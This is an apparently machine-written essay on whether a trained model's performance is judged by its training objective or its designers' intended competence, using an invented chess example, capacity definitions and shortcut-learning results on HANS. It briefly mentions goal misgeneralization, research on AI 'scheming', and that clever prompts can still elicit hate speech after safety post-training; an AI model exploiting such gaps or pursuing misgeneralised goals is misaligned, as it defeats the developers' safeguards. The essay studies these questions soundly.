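# What Makes a Trained AI Model's Performance Correct: Its Training Objective or Its Intended Competence

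## The question and an example

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it follows. Developers choose a numerical measure of performance, supply examples or a practice environment, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until it does well by that measure. Engineers call the adjusted program a model. Image classifiers, translation tools and chatbots are all made this way.

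The measure is nearly always a stand-in for something else. The makers of a chatbot, for instance, want sensible answers, but they measure how well it predicts the next word of existing text because that is easy to compute. So a model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still fail to do what its designers wanted. Whether such a model has performed correctly depends on whether one judges it by the objective that shaped it or by the competence its designers had in mind, and there are serious arguments for each standard.

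### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. A deep learning model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Weights make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training can change. An input such as a picture, a sentence or a chess position enters as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the list, and the last layer produces the output. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless.

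Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The training procedure runs a picture from the training set through the network, which assigns a probability to each category. The procedure then compares these probabilities with the correct label and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. Working backwards through the layers, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The procedure repeats these steps with more pictures, and over very many repetitions the network becomes more likely to give the correct label the highest probability. This is supervised learning, in which the training data contain the right answer for every example.

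In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than from right answers. Each action affects the situation the system faces next and brings a reward, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. Training raises the total reward the system can expect over a whole course of action. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. An action that leaves the score unchanged may still be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible. The learning method therefore keeps an estimate of each action's value, and after each action it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Repeated updates raise the estimates for the earlier actions that led to a high score.

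Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually go through both kinds of training. In the first stage, the model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. The right answer is the word that actually comes next, so no human has to label anything. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples or reward it for certain answers. These may be answers that human judges prefer, or answers to mathematical and programming tasks that a computer can check.

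After training, people use the model on new inputs, often with its parameters fixed. They no longer need to compute a loss or reward, and anyone who wants to know whether the model's outputs are correct must supply a standard for judging them.

### What has to be kept apart

A *capacity* is something a model can do reliably under suitable conditions; "capability" and "ability" mean the same here. Each capacity has a *success condition*, which an output must meet to count as a successful exercise of that capacity. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses the example of adding two-digit numbers. The success condition for that capacity is that the output equals the sum. The same output can meet the success condition of one capacity and miss that of another, which causes most of the difficulty in answering the title question.

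The *training objective* is the loss that training reduces or the reward that it increases, as computed on the training data or in the training environment. The *intended competence* is what the designers wanted the model to be able to do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses language models as an example of the two differing. The objective is in effect to find a model that predicts the next word, as a proxy for finding one that responds sensibly to any prompt. The primer describes this proxy as powerful but far from perfect.

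Designers cannot always close this gap by building their preferences into the loss. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a hypothetical engineer who needs a system to give advice about possible pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model outputs a probability of pneumonia, and a further step turns that probability into advice. The paper argues that weighting the loss by how much each kind of mistake matters to people can systematically backfire, even though it seems sensible. This is because the loss affects both how the model classifies an image given what it has learned and what it learns from the images in the first place.

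Neither the training objective nor the intention determines what the model actually learns to do. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two different settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data and then behave differently on later inputs. Which setting training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on accidents such as the random starting values. Training also does not always reach the best available score, so a model's training objective cannot be reliably inferred from its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) therefore uses a separate term, "behavioral objective", for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise.

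CSET distinguishes the task the designer wants, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. These distinctions are enough to describe a mismatch, but not to settle the dispute over which of the three sets the success condition.

### An invented chess position

The following example is made up, though there are real chess models trained to predict human moves, such as Maia, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). A developer collects many games between average players and trains a model to predict the next move. In one position, 60% of these players make a blunder, a move that throws the game away, 30% find a sound move, and 10% play something else, which is treated here as a single third option for simplicity.

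One model, the *matching model*, gives each of the three options exactly the probability with which the players choose it. Another, the *sound-move model*, gives the sound move 98% and each of the other two 1%.

The loss in each game is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the player's actual move. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm.

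| Player's move | Share of players | Matching model: probability | Matching model: loss | Sound-move model: probability | Sound-move model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | 60% | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| Sound move | 30% | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Something else | 10% | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.01 | 4.605 |

Neither model has the lower loss in every game. When the player finds the sound move, the sound-move model does far better, 0.020 against 1.204. Training, however, works on the average over many games, and for that one multiplies each loss by the share of players who make the move and adds up the results:

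Matching model: 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

Sound-move model: 0.6 × 4.605 + 0.3 × 0.020 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 2.763 + 0.006 + 0.461 ≈ 3.23 nats.

The matching model has a much lower expected loss. No other set of probabilities would do better in this position, and the same holds in general for this kind of loss. The remaining 0.90 nats come from differences between the players, who can't be identified from the position alone, and not from a defect in the model.

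Suppose the matching model is now used to play. Someone has to decide how to turn its probabilities into a move. If the program draws a move at random according to those probabilities and selects the blunder, has the model succeeded?

The model made no error by the standard of its training objective. The loss applies to the probabilities, not the move, and the probabilities could not have been better. Even if we judge the move itself, the blunder is the best single guess at what an average player would do here. Under this standard, an error would be a probability that differs from how often players actually make a move, such as the 98% that the sound-move model gives the best move.

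For a designer who wanted strong play, the blunder is a failure that will recur about six out of every ten times the position comes up. This designer would much rather have the sound-move model, even though its loss is 3.23. If the sound-move model were trained further and the training worked as it should, its loss would fall towards 0.90 and its chess would get worse.

The program suits a designer who wanted a human-like sparring partner, because the blunder is a kind of mistake that learners will meet in real games and should practise punishing. Even so, this designer's standard is not quite the same as the training objective. Suppose someone changed the program so that it always played the most probable move. The model's probabilities and loss would stay the same, but the program would be a worse sparring partner, because it would blunder in this position every time, which average players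 do not do.

What the model learned is a separate question. Suppose the blunder is a greedy capture. A model that had learned how average players assess a position might give the capture a 60% probability, but so might a model that had learned only how often those players capture when they can. The two could be indistinguishable on the training games. They would differ in a position where the capture is so obviously bad that hardly anyone would play it. The second model would still rate the capture as likely there, which would disappoint the designer of the sparring partner as well.

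### Three answers

One answer is that training sets the standard. Butlin explains the underlying idea, from the philosophy of biology and of mind, that a thing's origins can ground standards of success for what it does. A heart can work well or badly because natural selection preserved hearts for a certain effect. Training similarly preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. Butlin writes that what makes a reinforcement learning system's outputs correct is how they contribute to maximising reward. On this view, the matching model in the chess case has its parameters because they lowered the loss, so the loss sets the standard, regardless of what anyone hoped the model would do.

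According to the rival answer, a model is an artefact, and an artefact is for whatever its designers made it to do. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) takes from the philosophy of technology a distinction between an artefact's effect function, roughly what it brings about, and its purpose function, roughly the end that this effect is supposed to serve. If the effect doesn't serve that end, the artefact is the wrong tool for the job, however smoothly it runs. The designer who wanted strong play can make this complaint about the matching model.

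The training standard is partly a human one too, because people choose training objectives. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) stresses that human intention fixes the objective before any learning can occur. A defender of the designers' standard can conclude that the objective has authority only because it expresses what the designers wanted, and has none where it misstates what they wanted. A defender of the training standard can reply that only the objective the designers actually chose affected the weights, not their unexpressed wishes. If the point of citing a function is to explain why the model is as it is, those wishes explain much less than the objective does.

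On another view, the standard comes from whoever tests or uses the model. Harding and Sharadin point out that evaluating a capacity requires first deciding what sort of task will bring it out and what will count as success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) goes further by defining a capability as present when average performance on a chosen metric stays significantly above a chosen baseline. Purposes also change with use. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* mentions a system that outputs a percentage likelihood of skin cancer. Reporting guidelines for such a system call for specifying the intended response, such as removing the lesion at a probability of 80%. In the chess example, a coach might use the matching model to find out which mistakes pupils are likely to make. Its designers may never have considered this purpose, but the blunder would be just the information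 the coach needed.

Some tests are still better than others. Harding and Sharadin note that a test that bears little resemblance to an ability is no evidence about that ability. But someone has to specify which ability is being tested, and the obvious sources to consult are the designers and the training history.

### What depends on the answer

One test of the matching model could count how often it agrees with a strong chess engine, and another could compare its probabilities with the choices of average players. In this position, it would do badly on the first and perfectly on the second. The results do not conflict, since the tests measure different capacities, but a report that the model "fails at chess" would mislead anyone who did not know which test was used. A single blunder is weak evidence in any case. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats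 a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because chance or an ambiguous question can also cause a failure.

The right repair depends even more directly on the answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against automatically blaming the objective and recommends tracing a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction of these. If the designers wanted strong play, they need a different objective or different games to train on. If they wanted a sparring partner and got the crude capturing habit, the objective may be fine and the training positions too uniform. A wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and scoring them. Better predictions would help if the system is failing through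 incompetence, but if its scoring is biased towards the wrong goal, they could make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

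## What it takes for a model to have a capacity

The claim that the matching model can predict average players but cannot play strong chess assumes some meaning of "can". Machine-learning researchers use the word often but seldom define it. Harding and Sharadin propose a definition adapted from philosophical work on human abilities.

### Turning a claim into a test

Harding and Sharadin analyse claims of the form "M is able to do X", where M is a model and X is an activity such as adding two-digit numbers. To check such a claim, an evaluator must first choose what they call an *operationalisation construct*, which generates queries and gives each one a success condition. Each query is an occasion for the model to show the capacity. For addition, each query is a pair of numbers.

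The running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One construct would have Kevin judge vases whose origins the evaluator already knows, counting a correct verdict as success. Another would have him list the features that identify a forgery.

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If Kevin's test contains only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. We have good reason to consider a test valid if it appears to match the ability, its results agree with those of other tests of that ability, and they don't closely track the results of tests for other abilities. The test should also resemble the conditions of use, so a program that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies should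 be tested on plenty of them. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of queries with a scoring rule, therefore can't define a capacity. It commits everyone to one construct, and what it measures may differ from what users need.

The evaluator also has to fix the *background conditions*. For Kevin, these include the lighting and how long he may look. For a language model, they include the wording of the prompt, any hidden instructions from the developer, and the rule for choosing a word from the model's scores. Harding and Sharadin count only the function that the parameters and architecture define as the model, and they admit that this boundary is largely a convention. With the boundary drawn there, the chess program that picks its moves at random and the version that always plays the most probable move run the same model under different background conditions.

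### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin work out what a good account of model capacities needs by examining the faults of a simple test. In this test, an evaluator gives a model one query under one set of conditions and credits it with the capacity if it succeeds.

A single success doesn't establish that a model has a capacity, because it may be luck. A hypothetical program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every word at random. It could produce any answer that a language model produces, yet hardly anyone would credit it with abilities. An account of capacities must therefore require *reliability*. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capacity.

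A single failure can mislead too. The linguist Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction between *competence* and *performance*. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* explains competence as what one can do under favorable conditions, and performance as what one does when extraneous factors are involved. Someone whose view of the page is blocked still has the capacity to read. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, whose strange failures may reflect a deep difference from human capacities or only a superficial one. Changing a language model's prompt can greatly raise its score without changing its parameters. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports Hu and Frank's finding that the extra demands of a task can also hide a capability. An account of capacities must therefore allow that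 a model can have a capacity it fails to show.

The *orthodox analysis*, as Harding and Sharadin call it, meets both of these requirements. It holds that M is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which M reliably does X. They believe most practitioners assume something like this, but they reject the analysis because reliable success can still be a coincidence.

Kevin might, for instance, be sorting the vases by their condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. He would get every vase right without detecting any forgeries. Similarly, a language model might answer "57" when a user types "What is 23 + 34?" and give the same answer to another user who has told it to output 57 whatever the question. The second answer is no evidence that the model can add. If every prompt contained the correct sum and an instruction to repeat it,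 the model would always be right, and under the orthodox analysis it would count as able to add. The remaining requirement is therefore *non-coincidence*. An account must explain why accidental successes are not evidence of a capacity, and offer a way to identify them.

Definitions of capability published in 2026 still rely on reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) places a task within a model's capability when the probability of a correct answer passes a threshold. The threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses and ensure that the model has the features needed to solve the task. It does exclude UNIFORM, but Kevin's case shows that a high success rate doesn't guarantee anything about how the successes were produced. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of structurally similar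 test items. This definition can expose Kevin's method, but only if evaluators put the shabby genuine vases in a separate group.

### Right answers from a faulty rule

Harding and Sharadin take their main real example of coincidence from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. McCoy and colleagues trained several models on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 such pairs. The best model, BERT, scored 84% on the MNLI test.

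They suspected that a model could score well with crude rules. The *lexical overlap* rule is to answer "entailed" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The *subsequence* rule requires those words to form an unbroken run, and the *constituent* rule requires them to form a complete grammatical unit. Each rule fails on sentences that no competent reader would find controversial:

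- "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge."
- "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced."
- "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept."

The training data rarely contradicted the rules. Among the MNLI pairs to which the overlap rule applies, 2,158 support it and 261 contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs for which the rules always give the answer "entailed", though that answer is wrong for half of them. Guessing would score 50% on either half. On the pairs for the three rules, BERT scored 95%, 99% and 98% where "entailed" was correct, and 16%, 4% and 16% where it was wrong. It scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, as with the judge and the lawyer.

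Such a test might be unfair. Buckner warns in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* against scoring machines by an inflated picture of human competence. But humans have also been tested on a sample of HANS, where online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers found it harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well whether entailment was the correct answer (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes, unlike BERT's, did not follow the rules.

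McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure more to the training data than to the networks. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT's scores on HANS rose to about 100%, while its MNLI score hardly changed. However, when they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT did well on some of the omitted types but scored 0% on others. The retrained model had learned something about when the crude rules fail, but its near-perfect score on HANS did not show that it could infer.

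The original result has held up for models of this kind. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the overlap pairs where entailment is wrong. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports fine-tuned models that labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailed. Larger language models vary much more. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on 3,000 HANS pairs per rule, first with a plain question and then with a request to reason step by step. The table shows two of these models beside BERT. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy where entailment is correct and the second is accuracy where it is not.

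| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |
| GPT-4, plain question | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, plain question | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, step by step | 59.7% / 74.6% | 52.5% / 56.8% | 53.9% / 41.7% |

GPT-4 mostly avoided the overlap rule, even though it is a model from 2023. The two rows for LLaMA2-Chat-13B show how hard it can be to separate competence from performance. The step-by-step prompt seems to have made the model less inclined to answer "entailed", without making it any better at telling when that answer was right. On the constituent pairs where entailment is wrong, its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, which on its own looks like evidence of a hidden capacity. But on the other half, where entailment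 is right, its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. The halves are of equal size, so its overall accuracy went from 48.4% to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing both times.

### Success when the model tries

To rule out coincidence, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about what explains an output. On their *conditional analysis*, M is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across queries, M's output succeeds at X if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. For short, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without meaning that it has a will or an intention. Such an explanation is good if it lets us correctly predict what the model would have output for a different input.

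This suggests a *perturbation test*. An output counts as directed at X if it changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to X and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. In the addition example, the evaluator can replace 23 with 24, or keep the numbers and reword the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the model is adding, its answer should change from 57 to 58 in the first case and stay 57 in the second. The model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its answer was not directed at addition. Repeating the number in the instruction explains the answer better, and the evaluator can confirm this by changing that number.

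The test also requires the output to stay the same when a change to the prompt leaves the sum the same. Suppose the user tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57, the correct sum. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" does not change the sum but may well change the output, so this correct answer was also a coincidence.

An output can pass the test for being an attempt at X and still be wrong. If a model usually responds to the numbers as an adder would, its occasional slips are failed attempts at addition. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard the outputs that were not attempts at X and calculate the success rate from the rest. Evaluators can then also compare models fairly, even though each may need a different prompt to do its best, because the test excludes prompts that give the answer away.

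However, an evaluator who discards outputs freely could excuse almost any failure. When BERT answers "entailed" because of overlapping words, its right answers on MNLI rightly stop counting as evidence that it can infer. But its wrong answers on HANS stop counting as evidence too, because they were not attempts at inference either. UNIFORM never tries to add, so it never tries and fails, and it trivially meets the definition if that is read as a bare "if–then". Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by warning that the evidence weakens as the number of attempts falls. Where a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, they suggest looking at its internal states as well.

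They raise a related difficulty themselves, about the post-training on human preferences that developers often use to stop a model from producing hate speech. They think this training mostly makes the model try less often without changing its success when it does try, which is why a clever prompt can still elicit hate speech. If no prompt could ever make the model try, it would be natural to say that it had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Their possible remedy is to require that some action practically available to the model would result in X. They measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are.

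The perturbation test can also be hard to apply, because evaluators may disagree about which changes are relevant. In translation, almost any change to the input calls for a different output. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes all the nouns from MNLI items, which ought to remove much of what a reader needs, yet GPT-4o keeps 56% of its above-chance performance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 49%. The models may be using superficial clues or remembering the items. But the remaining words may also be enough to settle some items properly, in which case an unchanged answer would not be evidence of a shortcut. To tell the difference, an evaluator would have to decide what a sound inference requires for each item.

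The word "try" is open to a different objection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals by AI systems, for describing models in terms of beliefs and goals that the findings do not support. Most of this criticism does not apply to Harding and Sharadin, because their notion of trying requires so little. A thermostat passes the perturbation test for responding to temperature, since it reacts to cold and not to the colour of the walls. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model has goals in any richer sense.

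### Accurate, adroit and apt

Ernest Sosa similarly distinguishes success from creditable success in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), using the example of an archer. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. A skilful shot may be blown off course by one gust and back on to the target by another. That shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the second gust explains the hit.

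The model told to repeat 57 gives an accurate sum when it answers "57", but shows no skill in addition. BERT's correct answers on MNLI have the same fault when the overlap rule produced them. Sosa therefore agrees with Harding and Sharadin that a correct output is not enough and that what explains it matters.

Sosa's condition concerns why an attempt succeeded, while the conditional analysis concerns what the output was directed at. Suppose a model makes two slips while adding two numbers, and the slips cancel out. Its answer is a genuine attempt at addition and is correct, but it is not apt by Sosa's standard because it is correct by luck. The conditional analysis does not need to rule out that answer, because a model that depends on cancelling slips will get other sums wrong and so fail the reliability requirement.

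Sosa's scheme suits judging single performances and the conditional analysis suits judging lasting capacities, but both need a target. The archer chooses a target before shooting, which makes it easy to overlook how much the judgement depends on that choice.

### Where the analysis stops

Given an activity X and a construct for it, the conditional analysis gives a verdict on whether the model can do X. The evaluator supplies X, and nothing in the analysis shows that X, rather than some other activity, is the standard by which to judge the model.

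The matching model in the chess example, for instance, produces outputs directed at predicting average players. If we change the position so that the greedy capture tempts fewer of them, the model's probability for the capture should fall, even if the capture remains just as bad. On the conditional analysis, then, the program that drew the blunder was not attempting strong play at all. A designer who wanted a strong opponent will still complain, because the complaint is that the model was doing something else, and doing it well.

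Even a judgement about a single capacity can depend on someone's purposes. Harding and Sharadin allow that Kevin, who has memorised a large number of vases, would be able to detect forgeries when working for an auctioneer who handles only those vases, though he lacks that ability in general. Which setting matters depends on what the auctioneer wants from him.

A puzzle from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows that more testing would not supply the missing standard. Kripke defines a function, "quus", that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is now asked for 68 + 57. Their past answers fit both plus, which gives 125 here, and quus, which gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant plus all along.

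A model that computes Kripke's quus will answer "23 + 34" with 57, because both numbers are below 57. It will also answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and will keep its answer when the question is reworded, so it passes the perturbation test for addition whenever both numbers are below 57. Testing more pairs of two-digit numbers would soon distinguish quus from addition, since only 2,209 of the 8,100 possible pairs, about 27%, have both numbers below 57. But for any finite test, one can define many other functions that match addition on every tested pair and differ from it only for numbers larger than any in the test.

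It is reasonable to prefer plus, the simpler function, when guessing how the model will handle untested numbers. Harding and Sharadin leave room for this preference by requiring the *best* explanation of an output. Simplicity helps less once the model has answered "5" to 68 + 57. One evaluator concludes that the model cannot add numbers of this size, while another, who is interested in quus, records a correct answer. They can agree about every output the model would ever give and every capacity it has, and still disagree about whether the "5" was a mistake. Kripke raises a similar doubt about calculating machines, which count as breaking down only relative to what someone built them to compute.

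### Is there anything left to ask?

This may suggest that the title question is empty. If a model has countless capacities, each with its own success condition, then the matching model succeeds at prediction and fails at playing strong chess, and the answer "5" is right for quus and wrong for plus. Perhaps there is no further fact about whether the model performed *correctly*.

A model has fewer capacities than this suggests. UNIFORM's random words always meet some success condition, but it has almost no capacities, because its successes are neither reliable nor directed at anything. BERT's high score on MNLI was not enough to give it the capacity to infer. The requirements exclude many candidates but can leave more than one. The matching model can predict average players, estimate how often they blunder, and pick out positions that are hard for them, and no further experiment will show that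 one of these is its real task.

For some purposes, a list of what a model can do is enough. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write effective phishing emails does not need to know whether its designers or its training objective favoured them, because the danger is the same either way. The evaluator can therefore leave open whether the training objective or the intended competence makes the model's performance correct.

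But people also say that a model made a mistake, has a fault or needs repair, and a list of its capacities does not support these judgements. A kitchen scale that reads 200 grams for a 300-gram bag of flour is a bad scale, even if it is good at holding down a stack of papers. Anyone who calls it bad is treating weighing as the standard the scale must meet, a status that the other items on its list of capacities lack.

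The objector can reply that this authority is only relative, and that there is nothing more to say than that the scale is bad for weighing and good for holding down paper. That may be true, but it needs an argument, because it answers the title question by claiming that neither the process that shaped a model nor its makers' purpose gives one success condition priority over the rest.

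## Training history as the source of the standard

Anyone who thinks one success condition has authority over the others must explain where that authority comes from. One developed proposal is that it comes from training, much as the standard for a heart comes from natural selection. A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping sets a standard for it, since pumping is why animals have hearts.

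For trained models, the argument goes as follows:

1. If a feature of a system is there because of an effect that it has had, producing that effect is the feature's function.
2. A function sets a standard of success. The feature works properly when it produces the effect and fails when it does not.
3. Training keeps or changes a model's weights because of their effects.
4. So a trained model's weights have functions, and these functions set a standard for what the model does.

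The conclusion does not mention designers, so the matching model in the chess example answers only to the moves of average players.

### Functions with a history

Biologists who give a trait a function often mean to explain why the trait exists. Garson, in *The strangeness of functions*, calls this explanatory depth. It seems puzzling because an effect can't bring about its own cause. A zebra's stripes may deter biting flies today, but the zebra was born with them. The *selected-effects theory* solves the puzzle by appealing to the stripes of the zebra's ancestors. Flies bit striped ancestors less often, so those ancestors left more offspring, which inherited the stripes. On this theory, the function of today's stripes is whatever earlier stripes did that helped them spread.

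Larry Wright gave an early version of the idea in 1973. Roughly, he held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In 1984, Ruth Millikan tied functions more closely to ancestry. On her account, a deformed heart that has never pumped blood still has the function of pumping it, since it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped blood. A theory of function must distinguish what a thing is for from what it can do in order to allow for malfunction.

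Nicholas Shea extended the approach beyond evolution in 2018. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes three kinds of process that Shea says can stabilise a way of behaving: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. A rat that gets food whenever it presses a lever will keep pressing, and the food explains the habit even though no ancestor of the rat ever met a lever. Butlin reports that Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often by using representations.

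### From animals to networks

Butlin applies this to machine learning. In his account, a process that generates standards has five elements: an entity with features that can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist.

The training of the matching model has more or less these elements. The network is the entity and its weights are the features. The collection of games is the environment, a position is an input, and the probabilities are the output. The feedback is the comparison with the move the player made. The requirement that outputs affect the environment fits least well, since the probabilities affect only the loss and not the games. If supervised learning is to produce functions, Butlin has to count an effect on the loss as enough.

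A stabilised feature has the function of doing whatever caused it to become stable. The image classifier AlexNet may develop a pattern of internal activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights through which this pattern leads to the answer "panda", because that answer is right when the picture shows a panda. Those weights then have the function of producing "panda" for pandas, and they fail when they produce it for a skunk. The standard still applies after training ends, because freezing the weights does not change how they came about.

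Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can produce something more, namely *goals*. To see why, consider an invented game with two opening actions. Grabbing a trinket earns 1 point and ends the game. Picking up a key earns nothing, but the player can then open a chest worth 10 points. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, adjusts its estimate of an action's value by a fraction of an error:

error = reward + discount × (best estimate in the new situation) − old estimate

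Suppose that all estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9 and each update moves the estimate by half of the error.

The first time the system takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. Opening the chest then produces an error of 10, and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the system takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for taking it rises to 2.25. The estimate for the trinket can never exceed 1, so from then on the system will take the key whenever it picks the action with the higher estimate.

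The system prefers the key because of what the key leads to, and Butlin argues that this kind of explanation justifies saying that the system has a goal. The feedback includes both the next situation and the reward, and the learning method uses the connection between them to make a higher total reward more likely. The goal belongs to the whole system because the whole system acts and faces the results.

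AlexNet's answer to one picture, by contrast, does not affect which picture comes next, and its learning method would ignore such an effect if there were one. AlexNet therefore performs a function without pursuing a goal, as a heart does. Butlin concludes the same about language models that have only learned to predict text. In use, such a model adds each word it produces to its own input, but during training it never learned from the effects of its own words.

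The distinction affects what counts as an error. Each of AlexNet's labels is right or wrong on its own. In the game, taking the key is correct and grabbing the trinket is a mistake, even though the trinket earns a point and the key earns nothing.

### A leaking hose

Wright's formula gives functions to things that have none. Butlin cites a 1976 example from Christopher Boorse, in which a gas hose keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because of this effect, but poisoning repairers is not its function, so the premise that such effects are functions is false as it stands.

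Shea lists the processes that count instead of looking for a general formula. Butlin accepts this and adds that real learning processes have functions themselves, because they originate in natural selection or deliberate design. A self-protecting leak has neither origin. Shea and Butlin include learning because it can build complicated adaptations step by step, while the leak only persists. This reason responds to the objection that a list compiled to fit the cases we already accept doesn't explain much.

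A more principled restriction is to require competition. Striped zebras did better than plainer ones, whereas the leak in the hose had no rival leaks to beat. Garson has defended a version that requires a trait to do better than its rivals in a population, either by leaving more copies or by lasting longer. But this restriction may exclude neural networks as well as the hose.

### One network and no rivals

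In natural selection, many different individuals exist at the same time and some leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for lowering the loss, modifies a single network rather than selecting one from many. If functions require selection in the strict sense, training seems unable to produce them.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that reinforcement learning and evolution have a deep formal connection. They illustrate this with a simple learner that picks responses at random in proportion to their weights, and increases the weight of a response that succeeds. One can read the weights as the proportions of types in a population, and success as fitness. Suppose two responses start with equal weights, and each round of learning doubles the weight of the better one relative to the other. The chance of picking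 the better response rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. If two types in a population start out equally common and one leaves twice as many offspring as the other, its share of the population rises through the same fractions.

This account works well for a learner with few possible responses. It is less convincing for a deep network, where one weight can contribute to thousands of different outputs and there is no set of alternative weights to select from. Gradient descent also relies on how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different. The rejected weight values never existed, so they never had any effects.

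A better reply is that the objection would also deny functions to animals' learned habits, since the rat at the lever is also a single system that feedback modifies. Few people who accept selected effects would want to accept that conclusion. As for the hypothetical changes, the calculation starts from what the network did with actual examples. A weight tends to settle where moving it either way would raise the average loss, and it then has its value because of what the network does with it. Butlin himself claims only an imperfect analogy between selection and learning.

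This does not give every weight a function. Some weights hardly affect the loss and stay close to their random starting values, much as some mutations spread by luck. The premise about training is true of the weights that feedback shaped, and the argument depends only on those.

### How much authority a function has

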